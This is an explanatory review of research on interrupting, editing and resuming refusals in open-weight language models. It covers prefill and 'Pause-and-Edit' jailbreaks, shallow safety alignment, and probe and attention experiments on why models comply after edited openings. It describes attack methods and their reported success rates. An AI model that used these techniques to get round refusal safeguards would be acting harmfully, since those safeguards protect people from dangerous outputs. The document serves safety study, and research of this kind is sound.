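# Do refusals survive mid-response? Interrupting, editing and resuming a refusal in open-weight language models

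## What does it mean to interrupt, edit and resume a refusal?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build chat assistants on such models and train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. People who use an assistant through a company's website can argue with a refusal, but they usually can't change its wording while the model is producing it. The developer of an open-weight model, however, has published its trained parameters (usually billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. They can then stop the model partway through a refusal, edit what it has written so far and let it continue. In some tests, the model then answers the request it had been refusing.

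Refusals matter more in open-weight models because these models have few other safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests and replies. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that a person running a model locally can switch such screens off, which leaves the model's trained tendency to refuse as the main safeguard.

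### How a chat model writes a reply

The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and hands the longer sequence back to the model, which computes a fresh set of probabilities. This loop runs once per token until the reply ends. If x stands for the request and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ for the reply tokens so far, each pass computes

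P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for position t, given the request and everything that already stands in the reply.

Early tokens therefore shape later ones. Once a reply begins "The capital of France is", almost all the probability for the next word goes to "Paris". Models also tend to continue harmful text coherently. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each point in a sentence as a choice between continuing the meaning and producing a token that ends the sentence, after which the subject can change. In its experiments, models given harmful requests that broke off mid-sentence tended to continue the sentence. Broken-off replies are a similar but separate case, where this tendency probably persists to some degree.

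This loop doesn't distinguish between speakers, because the model receives a single long sequence. Developers represent a conversation with a chat format, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. They train the model on many conversations in this format, so it learns to write in the assistant's role after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and to produce an end marker when the reply is complete. The model keeps extending the reply until that end marker appears, and then the software stops the loop.

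The markers show whose turn it is, but not who typed the words inside it. If a person inserts a sentence after the assistant's opening marker, it takes the same position as a sentence the model generated, and the model processes it in the same way.

Safety training changes these same probabilities. Developers show the model examples of good replies, or adjust it according to ratings of its replies, until it reliably refuses harmful requests. According to Struppek and colleagues, such training often teaches the model to give high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful request. A refusal therefore comes from much higher probabilities for refusal tokens at certain positions in the reply, rather than from a rule that blocks a topic. Often the effect is mainly in the first few tokens, a pattern that researchers call shallow alignment.

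### Who controls the partial response

The partial response is the text a model has generated when its reply is stopped early. A hosted service keeps this text on the company's servers, but on a private machine it is ordinary text in the memory of a program that the user controls. The user can stop the loop described above, edit the text and restart the loop, which cannot check whether the text it receives is the text it produced.

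Editing a partial response takes far less work than other ways of removing refusals because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), for example, describes a method that disables refusals by modifying the weights, and people can also retrain an open-weight model on examples of compliance.

Software supports this kind of control because it is useful. A programmer who needs a reply as a data table can type the table's opening and have the model fill in the rest. A novelist whose chapter broke off at a length limit can press "continue", perhaps after correcting a character's name in the second paragraph. Text placed at the start of the model's reply, before the model has written anything, is called a prefill. Several commercial providers also offer prefilling, according to *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025), which traces the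 feature to structured output and the continuation of conversations. Hosted and local models therefore differ less than they first appear to in how much control users have over the beginning of a reply.

Interruptions later in a response also have legitimate uses. Some models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, which can be slow. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average per problem on one programming benchmark. A user might want an early answer, or might notice a mistake in the original question and want to correct it without starting over. Some local chat programs already have improvised ways of doing this. Wu and colleagues could not test closed models, whose interfaces do not support interrupting and updating the reasoning.

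They stopped models partway through mathematics and programming problems, inserted new information that changed the correct answer, and let the models resume. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the new information arrived late. When the interruption came 30% of the way through the reasoning, roughly 80% of the errors that followed such updates came from what they call self-doubt, in which the model failed to validate the new information and work it into its answer. None of these problems involved a refusal, so the numbers do not transfer. But the results show that a resumed model doesn't always follow the latest insertion. The earlier text still affects what it writes, and in an edited refusal that text may include the refusal.

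### The operation in symbols

Take a harmless example. A library runs a chat assistant whose developer has trained it not to give away the endings of detective novels. A reader asks who committed the murder in a certain book, and the model writes:

"I am sorry but I cannot reveal the ending"

Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The reader, who happens to be running the model, stops it here.

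Call the request x, including the chat markers around it. The partial response is r₁, …, rₖ, with k = 9. A mid-response edit is any change to the partial response before generation resumes: the reader may delete words, insert them or replace them. Call the edited text e. It can be longer or shorter than the original. When the loop starts again, the software draws the next token from

P(next token | x, e),

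adds it to e, and carries on as usual.

Struppek and colleagues define a prefill with nearly the same expression, in which the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the reply and the model draws token k + 1 given the request and those tokens. Wu and colleagues describe interruption in two stages. The model first receives a question and produces part of its reasoning. It then receives the question, that partial reasoning and some inserted tokens, and produces the rest. Their procedure only adds text where the reasoning was interrupted, whereas an edit to a refusal may also remove text.

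The original refusal r does not appear in the expression for the next token. The model computes that token from only its parameters and the current token sequence. The parameters stay fixed during generation, so they store nothing about the conversation. Once the reader removes a word from the sequence, the model can no longer use it to compute the next token.

To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the software keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. The results at each position depend on the token there and all the tokens to its left. Suppose the reader keeps "I am sorry" and replaces the other six words. The stored results for the first three words remain valid because nothing at or before those positions has changed. The software has to discard the results for the other six and compute new ones for the replacement text.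 If it kept the old results, later tokens would still depend on the deleted refusal, and the formula above would no longer describe what happens. Once those results are discarded, the deleted words have no effect on later tokens.

Suppose one reader lets the model write its full nine-word refusal, deletes it, types an opening of her own and resumes. A second reader types the same opening before the model has written anything. In both cases the model continues from the same x and the same e, so it assigns the same probabilities to the next token, apart from rounding differences in the arithmetic. Random sampling may still give the two readers different replies, but no more different than two attempts by the same reader would be. The deleted refusal leaves no trace in the model, so replacing a whole refusal is the same as a prefill.

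Someone could type any e by hand as a prefill, including one that contains half a refusal, and the model could not distinguish it from an edited reply. An edited refusal is a separate case because of what e contains. A typical prefill suggests compliance and shows no sign of declining. If the edit keeps some of the refusal, the next token depends on text that suggests both compliance and refusal, so tests of ordinary prefills don't settle what the model will do.

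The same applies to a refusal that follows a reasoning stage. Suppose the library's model first writes several sentences of working text, concluding that it should protect the ending, and only then begins its answer. If a reader deletes only the visible answer, the grounds for the refusal remain in the sequence, before whatever the reader types. To return to a plain prefill, the reader would have to delete the working text too.

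### Four cases that look alike

Researchers have tested several kinds of intervention in which a model continues text it did not entirely generate. They differ in what the reply already contains when the model resumes, so a result for one is at best indirect evidence about another.

| Case | What stands in the reply when generation resumes | What the test reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | An opening supplied from outside; the model has written nothing | Whether the model refuses after a beginning that it did not write |
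| Insertion at a likely refusal | The model's own text so far, followed by inserted text; no refusal has appeared | Whether the model still refuses after someone has headed the refusal off |
| Edit to a visible refusal | Part of a refusal, or the reasoning that led to it, together with the changes | Whether the remaining refusal text brings the reply back to declining |
| Deep resumption | A long stretch of harmful reply | Whether the model can break off after many harmful tokens |

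To insert text at a likely refusal, a program must monitor token probabilities during generation. When tokens that typically open a refusal become likely, the program adds its own text before the model produces them. The model was close to refusing, but the reply contains no refusal text that could steer the continuation away from the insertion. The same is true of a prefill, but this insertion may come later, after the model has written part of the reply itself.

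In the library example, the reader edits the visible refusal by keeping its first three words, "I am sorry", and replacing the remaining six with four words that begin to identify the culprit. Now e has seven tokens, and the model draws the eighth. Apologies often precede refusals, so this one makes a return to the refusal more likely, perhaps in the next sentence, while the four new words make a name more likely. Had the reader kept all nine words and added the four after them, the reply would contain a complete refusal followed by the start of an answer, and the model would presumably be more likely to decline. How likely it is to decline in either version has to be measured, and may depend on the model, on how much of the refusal survives and on whether the cut falls inside a sentence or between two.

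In deep resumption, the researcher starts the model at a point far into a reply that is already harmful, with no refusal text, and checks whether it stops. The important quantity is depth, the number of reply tokens before that point. Deep resumption is formally a very long prefill. It is a separate category here because some developers train models specifically to return to refusing after a reply has begun harmfully (deep alignment), and short prefills test this training only weakly.

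These cases overlap. An insertion at the first token is a prefill, and so is an edit that removes the whole refusal. An exact description of the text in the model's context when generation resumed is therefore more informative than a study's name for its attack.

### The Dakota State project

*Mid-Generation Jailbreaks in Open-Source LLMs Using a Pause-and-Edit Attack* (Singh, More, Aryal and Spanier, 2026) sets out to study the edited refusal directly. (A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to answer a request its training taught it to refuse.) The work is a poster abstract, without figures, for the annual research symposium at Dakota State University in the United States. It describes an attack, which it names "Pause-and-Edit", that interrupts a refusal, modifies it and resumes it, and proposes that this can make the model override its original safety decision.

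The programme of Dakota State University's *Research Week Symposium* (2026) includes a fuller abstract, for a talk by Singh and More on 26 March 2026. The team used 390 harmful prompts in 13 categories on several open-weight models, and names three of them: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Qwen3-14B and CodeLlama-7B. They report "conversion rates" of up to 99.7% in some models and conclude that defences should monitor the whole reply, not only its beginning.

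That number is striking but hard to interpret, because the abstract doesn't define conversion. The word suggests the share of initial refusals that turned into harmful replies, which would exclude prompts the model answered without an edit, but it could also mean the share of all 390 prompts. If each prompt counted once, either reading implies that the most vulnerable model resisted only one edit, because two failures among 390 would already lower the rate to 99.5%. The abstract also omits the rates for individual models and how the team judged whether a reply was harmful. Keyword matching, human readers and a second model can produce quite different judgments. The three named models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and two of them date from 2023.

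The more serious problem is that it is unclear which case the team tested. According to the Dakota State University programme, the attack removes the refusal text and inserts a cooperative continuation before generation resumes. If the team removed the whole refusal and no earlier reasoning remained, then by the argument above they tested a prefill. Their high figure would then agree with the prefill results of Struppek and colleagues, whose success rates often exceed 95%, but it would add little evidence about whether a model can return to refusing when part of its refusal remains. In the poster abstract, however, Singh and colleagues write of modifying the refusal, which could include edits that keep some of the original words.

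A fairly simple comparison would separate the two possibilities. The experimenter would insert the same text into the same replies twice, once after deleting the whole refusal and once after deleting all but its first sentence, and count how often the model went back to refusing in each case. Any difference between the counts would be due to the surviving refusal text. If the counts matched, prefill experiments, which are easier to run and far more common, could stand in for tests of edited refusals, at least for that model and that kind of edit.

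## Why does a refusal depend on its first words?

How a model continues an edited refusal depends partly on which parts of a reply its safety training affected. If the training made declining more likely at every position, the model could return to refusing after almost any text. If it changed only the opening, replacing the opening would remove most of the protection. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed that current training mostly affects the opening, which is known as shallow alignment.

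Qi and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions. A base model has learned to continue text but has had no training to refuse. Developers produce the aligned version by training the base model further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Qi and colleagues argue that the two differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to the first few tokens of a reply. Other researchers had already noticed that further training tends to change early tokens more than late ones. Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper linked this pattern to refusals and used it to explain several known attacks.

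Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

A change to the opening is enough to make a model look safe because the probability of a whole reply is a product. Take the library assistant again, and let h be a reply that gives away the ending, with h₁ its first word:

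P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Suppose both factors are 0.9 in the base model, so that it reveals the ending 81% of the time. Training then cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. The product falls to 0.0009, so a tester who asks for the ending will almost never get it. But if a reader types h₁ herself, the probability of the rest is still 0.9. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1.

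### Measuring the change at each position

To find out where training changed a model, researchers give the aligned and base versions the same request and the same beginning of a reply, and compare their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and then averages these logarithms, weighting each token by its probability in the aligned model. If P is the aligned model's distribution and Q the base model's, then

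D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the library's model has only two candidates for its first word: "I", which would open a refusal, and "The", which would open an answer. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

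0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

Now suppose the reply already reads "The murderer is the", and the next word either breaks off the answer or names the culprit. The base model gives these options probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, and the aligned model gives them 0.03 and 0.97. The divergence is about 0.002, nearly 800 times smaller. Training has raised the chance of breaking off by half, but only to 3%.

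Qi and colleagues needed harmful replies for this comparison, but aligned models rarely produce any. They therefore used answers to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. They fed these answers to the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and computed the divergence between the two versions at every token. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

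Fine-tuning that undoes safety training also acts mostly on the opening of a response. When the same team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The model's token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens.

However, a divergence measures only the size of a difference. A high value could come from a change of tone as easily as from a greater tendency to refuse, so the curve alone doesn't prove that the early difference makes the aligned model safe. Testing that requires changing the opening and observing how the model continues.

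### Giving an untrained model the opening of a refusal

Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with the first words of a refusal, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 rate each result for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5.

| Model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
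| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, aligned | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, aligned | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two other openings left the base models with rates between 2.7% and 16.4%. With the best opening, a model that had never learned to refuse scored about as well as one that had. Patterns in ordinary text can explain this. People who write that they cannot do something seldom do it in the next sentence, and a base model learns this pattern from its training text. Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of making only the first words of a refusal likely, because the base model can already supply the rest.

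How often replies were harmful depended on the wording of the opening. After an opening that only apologized, roughly one reply in seven was still harmful. When the opening also declined the request, at most 2.1% of replies were harmful.

### Two predictions for an edited refusal

The first prediction is that refusal text left in the reply should make further refusal more likely, even in a model with weak safety training, because base models show the same effect. The table also gives some support to the earlier guess that a model is more likely to refuse when more of the refusal is left in the reply.

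The second prediction is that replacing the refusal should remove most of the effect of safety training. After the new text, the model continues from a point beyond the positions where training changed its probabilities most. At these later positions it behaves much like the base model, which answers harmful requests more often than not.

Neither prediction comes from a test of edited refusals. The refusal-opening experiment used base models, which continued directly from the opening. The divergence curve describes probabilities along fixed harmful answers that contained no refusal. Both predictions apply when an edit keeps half a refusal and adds the start of an answer, but the shallow-alignment account does not predict which effect is larger. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the beginning of a refusal and put a short harmful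 passage after it. More than three quarters of the continuations were harmful in the two chat models they tried, so the refusal opening can easily have the smaller effect.

### Why training changes mostly the opening

A refusal depends on its first words partly because training contains almost no examples of replies that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Qi and colleagues point out that human experts would not naturally write such replies for the model to imitate. By the time developers train the model on ratings of its own replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback), it opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes it for failing to recover from a bad opening.

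Training a model to imitate refusals also affects the first words more than later ones. At each position, the training procedure computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. Suppose the library's base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, for a loss of 3.0. After "I am sorry but I", it already gives "cannot" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The model has little left to learn at the later position, so most of the adjustment comes from the earlier one.

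Lyu and colleagues prove this for imitation and for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. They assume that after some position in the example, the base model assigns each next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. At those later positions, the sensitivity of the model's probabilities to its parameters is then below C√(2ε), where C is the upper limit on how strongly the parameters can affect the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. If ε is 0.02, the bound is a fifth of C. The harmful replies in the preference pairs meet the same condition, so training also largely preserves the base model's ability to continue them.

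The assumption is stronger than Lyu and colleagues' data support. They measured the probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the limit is C, which any probabilities would satisfy. They present the measurement as support for a weaker version of the idea, which seems right because the tendency is real but weaker than the theorem assumes.

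Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, studies training that scores whole replies. The objective in his analysis has two parts: it lowers the expected harm of a reply and penalises the model for moving away from its base version. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply once the first t tokens are known. Young proves that position t contributes

Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

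averaged over the preceding text, to the gradient of expected harm, which is the signal that tells the training procedure how to change the parameters. The second term inside the brackets is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make token yₜ more likely. The covariance is zero if every choice of yₜ leads to the same expected harm.

In the library example, suppose the reply already reads "The murderer is the butler". It has revealed the ending, so no later word can change the score. The same holds after a complete refusal if the model never reverses one. Only the words that determine the score receive a training signal, and the penalty keeps all the others at their base probabilities. Young calls the point where the outcome is settled the harm horizon, and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well developers optimise them.

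Real replies don't have such a clear horizon. A model could begin an answer and stop before reaching anything dangerous, so the middle of the reply would still matter. Young also covers this gradual case, showing that the less a position reveals about the final harm, the weaker the training signal there. But he computes how much a position reveals over replies the model tends to write. If the model seldom starts badly, or never turns back when it does, training gives it almost no signal to turn back. Qi and colleagues' point about rare bad openings follows from the same formula. Young shows that an added penalty for failing to recover would supply the missing signal, which is close to what later attempts to train for recovery do.

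The preference data may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals* found that the features that distinguish preferred replies are often in the early tokens. Training on such data gives a model less signal for changing later tokens.

### Training that changes later positions

Measurements on models with other kinds of training don't fit the claim that this weakness is inherent to language models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) comes close to making that claim, attributing the weakness to token-by-token training in general, whichever alignment method developers use. It argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction.

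*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures whether training made each token of an unsafe reply more or less likely. It subtracts the aligned model's log-probability for the token from the unaligned model's, so a positive number means the token became less likely. Changing the order of the training examples raised the average over positions 20 to 100 from 3.3, the comparison model's figure, to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, 3.3 corresponds to a 27-fold cut in the probability of a typical token, so training affected even the comparison model well past the opening, though less strongly.

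*SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. On harmful requests, the trained models diverged strongly from the base model throughout both the reasoning and the final answer. They diverged little on general requests, so a change of style alone is unlikely to explain the divergence.

The most detailed measurements come from *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026). They trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent and then an explicit decision to comply or refuse before replying. They compared each trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions, so any divergence between the two came from the training. The divergence spread over the positions where the assessment would normally stand, peaked around the decision and then gradually faded, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens.

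Two details limit the comparison with the 2024 curve. First, the "unaligned" models here were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, chat models that already refuse many requests, whereas Qi and colleagues started from base models. The new curve therefore shows only what one extra round of training added. Second, all versions were tested on the same fixed reply, written by a model without the special instructions, so the text contained no assessment or decision. Ma and colleagues located the decision by its usual position in the trained model's own output. The peak shows how deep into a reply the training had an effect, but is only indirect evidence of what happens while the model assesses a request. Still, a peak well beyond the first few tokens is hard to reconcile with the view that training can change only the opening.

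Ma and colleagues also repeated the refusal-opening test in their own format, on 104 attacks. When they fixed the decision as a refusal, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. When they kept that decision but added the first tokens of a harmful answer after it, a few tokens were enough to undo most of its protection in the untrained models. The trained Llama model stayed safe through more of these tokens and weakened gradually, while the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version. These results don't carry over directly to an edited refusal, because a labelled decision is not an ordinary refusal sentence, but in both cases the refusal remains in the text and compliance is added to it.

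## What happens inside the model?

When a model answers a harmful request after a prefill, it may no longer detect the harm, or it may detect it and answer anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes to produce each token.

For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called activations. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to these numbers. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the newest position into probabilities for the next token.

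A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off such a list. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher runs the model on requests with known labels, harmful or harmless, and fits a weight for each number in the list. For a new list a, the probe computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))),

where w·a is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights and b is a constant. A score near 1 means that the activations resemble those for harmful requests. To say that a model recognises harm means here only that a probe can read it from the activations.

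### What a probe reads after a prefill

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained such probes on activations at the last prompt token in four small chat models. The prefill was a short affirmative opening.

| Model | Refusal without prefill | Refusal with prefill | Probe score, harmful requests answered after prefill | Probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
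| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

Neither the prefill nor a mid-response edit can change these scores, because later text doesn't affect what the model has already computed for earlier tokens. Kwon acknowledges that this follows from how the models work. The informative part of the table is how high the scores are for requests the models went on to answer.

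A probe at this position may detect refusal rather than harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the last token of a request with activations at the last of the chat markers that follow it. Activations at the request's last token grouped requests by whether they were harmful, while those at the last marker grouped them by whether the model refused. Without the markers, Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%. Kwon's probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, and most of the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the probe could have learned to detect a coming refusal.

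A test with harmless requests that sound dangerous makes it less likely that the probe detects refusals. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrongly refused 59% of these requests, so a probe that detected refusals should have scored them much higher than their average of 0.23. The probe also doesn't simply react to alarming words, because harmful requests scored 0.98 with or without them. But it is sensitive to phrasing. Harmful requests from a different collection averaged only 0.49, which matters for using a probe as a monitor.

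Attacks that rewrite the request can change a probe's classification at the prompt. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied seven such attacks on five chat models. In Llama-2-7B, probes classified some of the rewritten requests as safe in every layer, and others as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones. The model's failure to recognize a request as harmful may explain much of these attacks' success, but it can't explain the success of a prefill or an edited refusal, which leave the request unchanged.

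The model's recognition of harm may still fade later in the reply. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) trained separate probes at each token position and found that harmful and harmless conversations became harder to tell apart once the context contained several harmful reply tokens. The model could therefore represent harm clearly at the prompt but more weakly at the position where it chooses the next token.

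However, activations measured inside a reply are hard to interpret. When Kwon measured how strongly the activations at the start of the reply pointed towards harm, the prefill lowered the value from 2.80 to 0.22. But an irrelevant, harmless remark in the same place lowered it further, to −0.82. The measurement partly reflects the words at that position, so the drop doesn't show that the model now represents the request as less harmful.

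With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the harm score at the prompt did help to predict which. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the internal state measured by the harm score still influences the reply when the prefill leaves the outcome open.

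### Restoring the signal

A probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The library assistant's activations might reveal that a reader wants the ending of a novel even if its refusals depend on something else. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can make a causal intervention, changing the activations while the model runs and observing whether its reply changes. A second run with an arbitrary change of the same size serves as a control, since almost any disturbance might interrupt a harmful reply.

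Kwon applied this method to Qwen2.5-1.5B under the prefill. The probe's weights define a direction d, along which activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones. The intervention replaced the activations a at chosen reply positions with

a + αd,

where α sets the strength. On 100 harmful requests, refusals rose to 48%, while arbitrary directions of the same size produced 14% on average. The arbitrary directions varied widely, from 0% to 60%, so some of the recovery probably came from disturbance alone. The difference persisted on requests that played no part in finding the direction (42% against 13%).

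Replacing all the activations at the start of the reply with average activations from harmful prompts, a more drastic change, brought refusals back to 100%. The control, which used average activations from harmless prompts, had the same effect. The model therefore returned to its usual refusal because the replacement had broken up the prefill, not because the activations came from harmful prompts.

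The effect also depended on position. Kwon divided a window consisting of the prefill and the next 18 tokens into halves and added the harm direction to different parts of it:

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

Adding the signal to the first half of the window had as much effect as adding it to the whole window, and in a follow-up test even the first third was enough. The signal also had to be added to the inserted words. When Kwon added it only to tokens the model had generated, at most 3% of replies were refusals. These results fit the account of shallow alignment, although they place the weak point in a short stretch of text rather than in the first word alone. The window is short, however, so its second half is still near the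 beginning of an ordinary reply.

Transferring the model's own refusing state worked better than adding the harm direction. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its replies to 260 harmful requests, once without the prefill, when it refused, and once with the prefill. Adding the difference between the two averages during prefilled replies to 100 other requests made the model refuse 74% of them. An arbitrary change of the same size caused no refusals. In Phi-3-mini, the refusal rates were 69% and 2%. The transfer raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

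That 74% is strong evidence that the early activations can determine whether the model refuses, but weaker evidence that adding the refusing state released a suppressed safety mechanism. Kwon recorded that state while the model was writing a refusal, so it probably carries information about the refusal's wording as well as the decision to refuse. Adding it may work much like supplying the opening of a refusal. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, such an opening was enough to make even base models without safety training decline.

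The wording of the prefill mattered too. Adding the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases when the prefill was a very short, noncommittal opening, but in only 6% to 12% when it was a longer opening that committed the reply to a detailed answer. By analogy, an edit that adds a long passage committing a refusal to an answer would be harder to recover from than one that adds a word or two. The analogy is loose because neither prefill contained any refusal text.

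### Cutting attention to the prefill

These interventions don't show how the prefill keeps influencing the response after the model starts writing. The model might repeatedly use the inserted words, or those words might affect only the first generated token, with each token then influencing the next. Studying attention is one way to test these possibilities.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which collect different information from earlier positions. A head gives every earlier position j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

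weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted average of information from those positions. Suppose a reader has typed the start of an answer into the library assistant's reply, and a head gives those words a total weight of 0.1. An experimenter can set that weight to zero and scale up the others so they add up to 1 again. The typed words are still in the text, but the head no longer takes information directly from them.

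Kwon cut attention to the prefill in every head while Qwen2.5-1.5B generated the early part of its reply, having fixed the hypothesis and what would refute it in advance. The control removed the same amount of attention from words in the prompt. The cut raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, compared with 50% in the control. Making the cut later in the reply, or halving the weights instead of removing them, had almost no effect. Refusal rates in Phi-3-mini were similar, at 25% after the cut and 1% in the control.

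So the early part of the reply still depends on the prefill, but that is only part of the explanation, since most replies still weren't refusals after the cut. The test also can't affect the first generated token, which the model computes from the activations at the last prefill token. This generated token stays in the text and can pass on some of the prefill's influence.

This dependence might arise because the prefill switches off a safety mechanism, or because the model simply continues the text in front of it, as it would any other text. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon repeated the test on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control stayed at 64%. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 68% to 30%, against 66% in the control. The base models depended on the prefill in much the same way, which suggests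 that ordinary text continuation explains most of its effect.

Safety training made some difference to what happened after the cut. In the chat model, 24% of the probability lost by the compliant continuation went to tokens that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. This difference could come from a mechanism the prefill had been suppressing, or from a learned tendency to refuse when no other continuation is strongly favoured. Kwon's measurements don't distinguish the two. The base-model result means that a disabled safety mechanism isn't needed as the main explanation, though one could still make a small contribution.

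### How far these results reach

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its full set of causal tests covers only two small models. The results were less clear-cut in a larger model, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, where the prefill reduced refusals from 98% to 24%. Cutting early attention to the prefill then reduced harmful content from 16% to zero, compared with 23% in the control, but refusals didn't rise, so weakening the prefill doesn't reliably restore refusal. Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, also recognised harm but mostly answered after the prefill. Kwon did not repeat the attention test on it.

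The refusal figures come from checking replies against a fixed list of phrases. A reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still be harmless, so Kwon also read 50 longer replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 that the list did not count as refusals, 45 gave harmful content, so the main finding holds despite the crude measure. Phrase matching was less accurate after the harm direction had been added, when many replies counted as failures were evasive and harmless, so it probably understated how much safe behaviour returned in those tests.

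All these tests used prefills. If a prefill influences the reply mostly through ordinary continuation, the words left in an edited refusal should likewise make the model more likely to return to refusing. The experiments don't measure how strong this effect is.

### Heads that favour continuing or refusing

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified particular attention heads behind the competition between continuing and refusing. They tested harmful requests followed by an instruction to continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually refused when the instruction was inside the user's turn, but gave harmful answers much more often when it came after the end of that turn. The instruction was then roughly where a prefill would be, although it was not the opening of an answer.

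To find the heads involved, Deng and colleagues copied the activations of one head at a time between a run that ended in refusal and one that ended in a harmful reply. They scored each head by how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the refusing run, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under the calculation they describe, a head that made no difference would get the highest score, so the paper probably reversed the two runs in its description. They labelled the heads using a separate test, in which they switched off each of the ten highest-scoring heads and counted harmful replies. They called a head a safety head if harmful replies increased without it, and a continuation head if they decreased.

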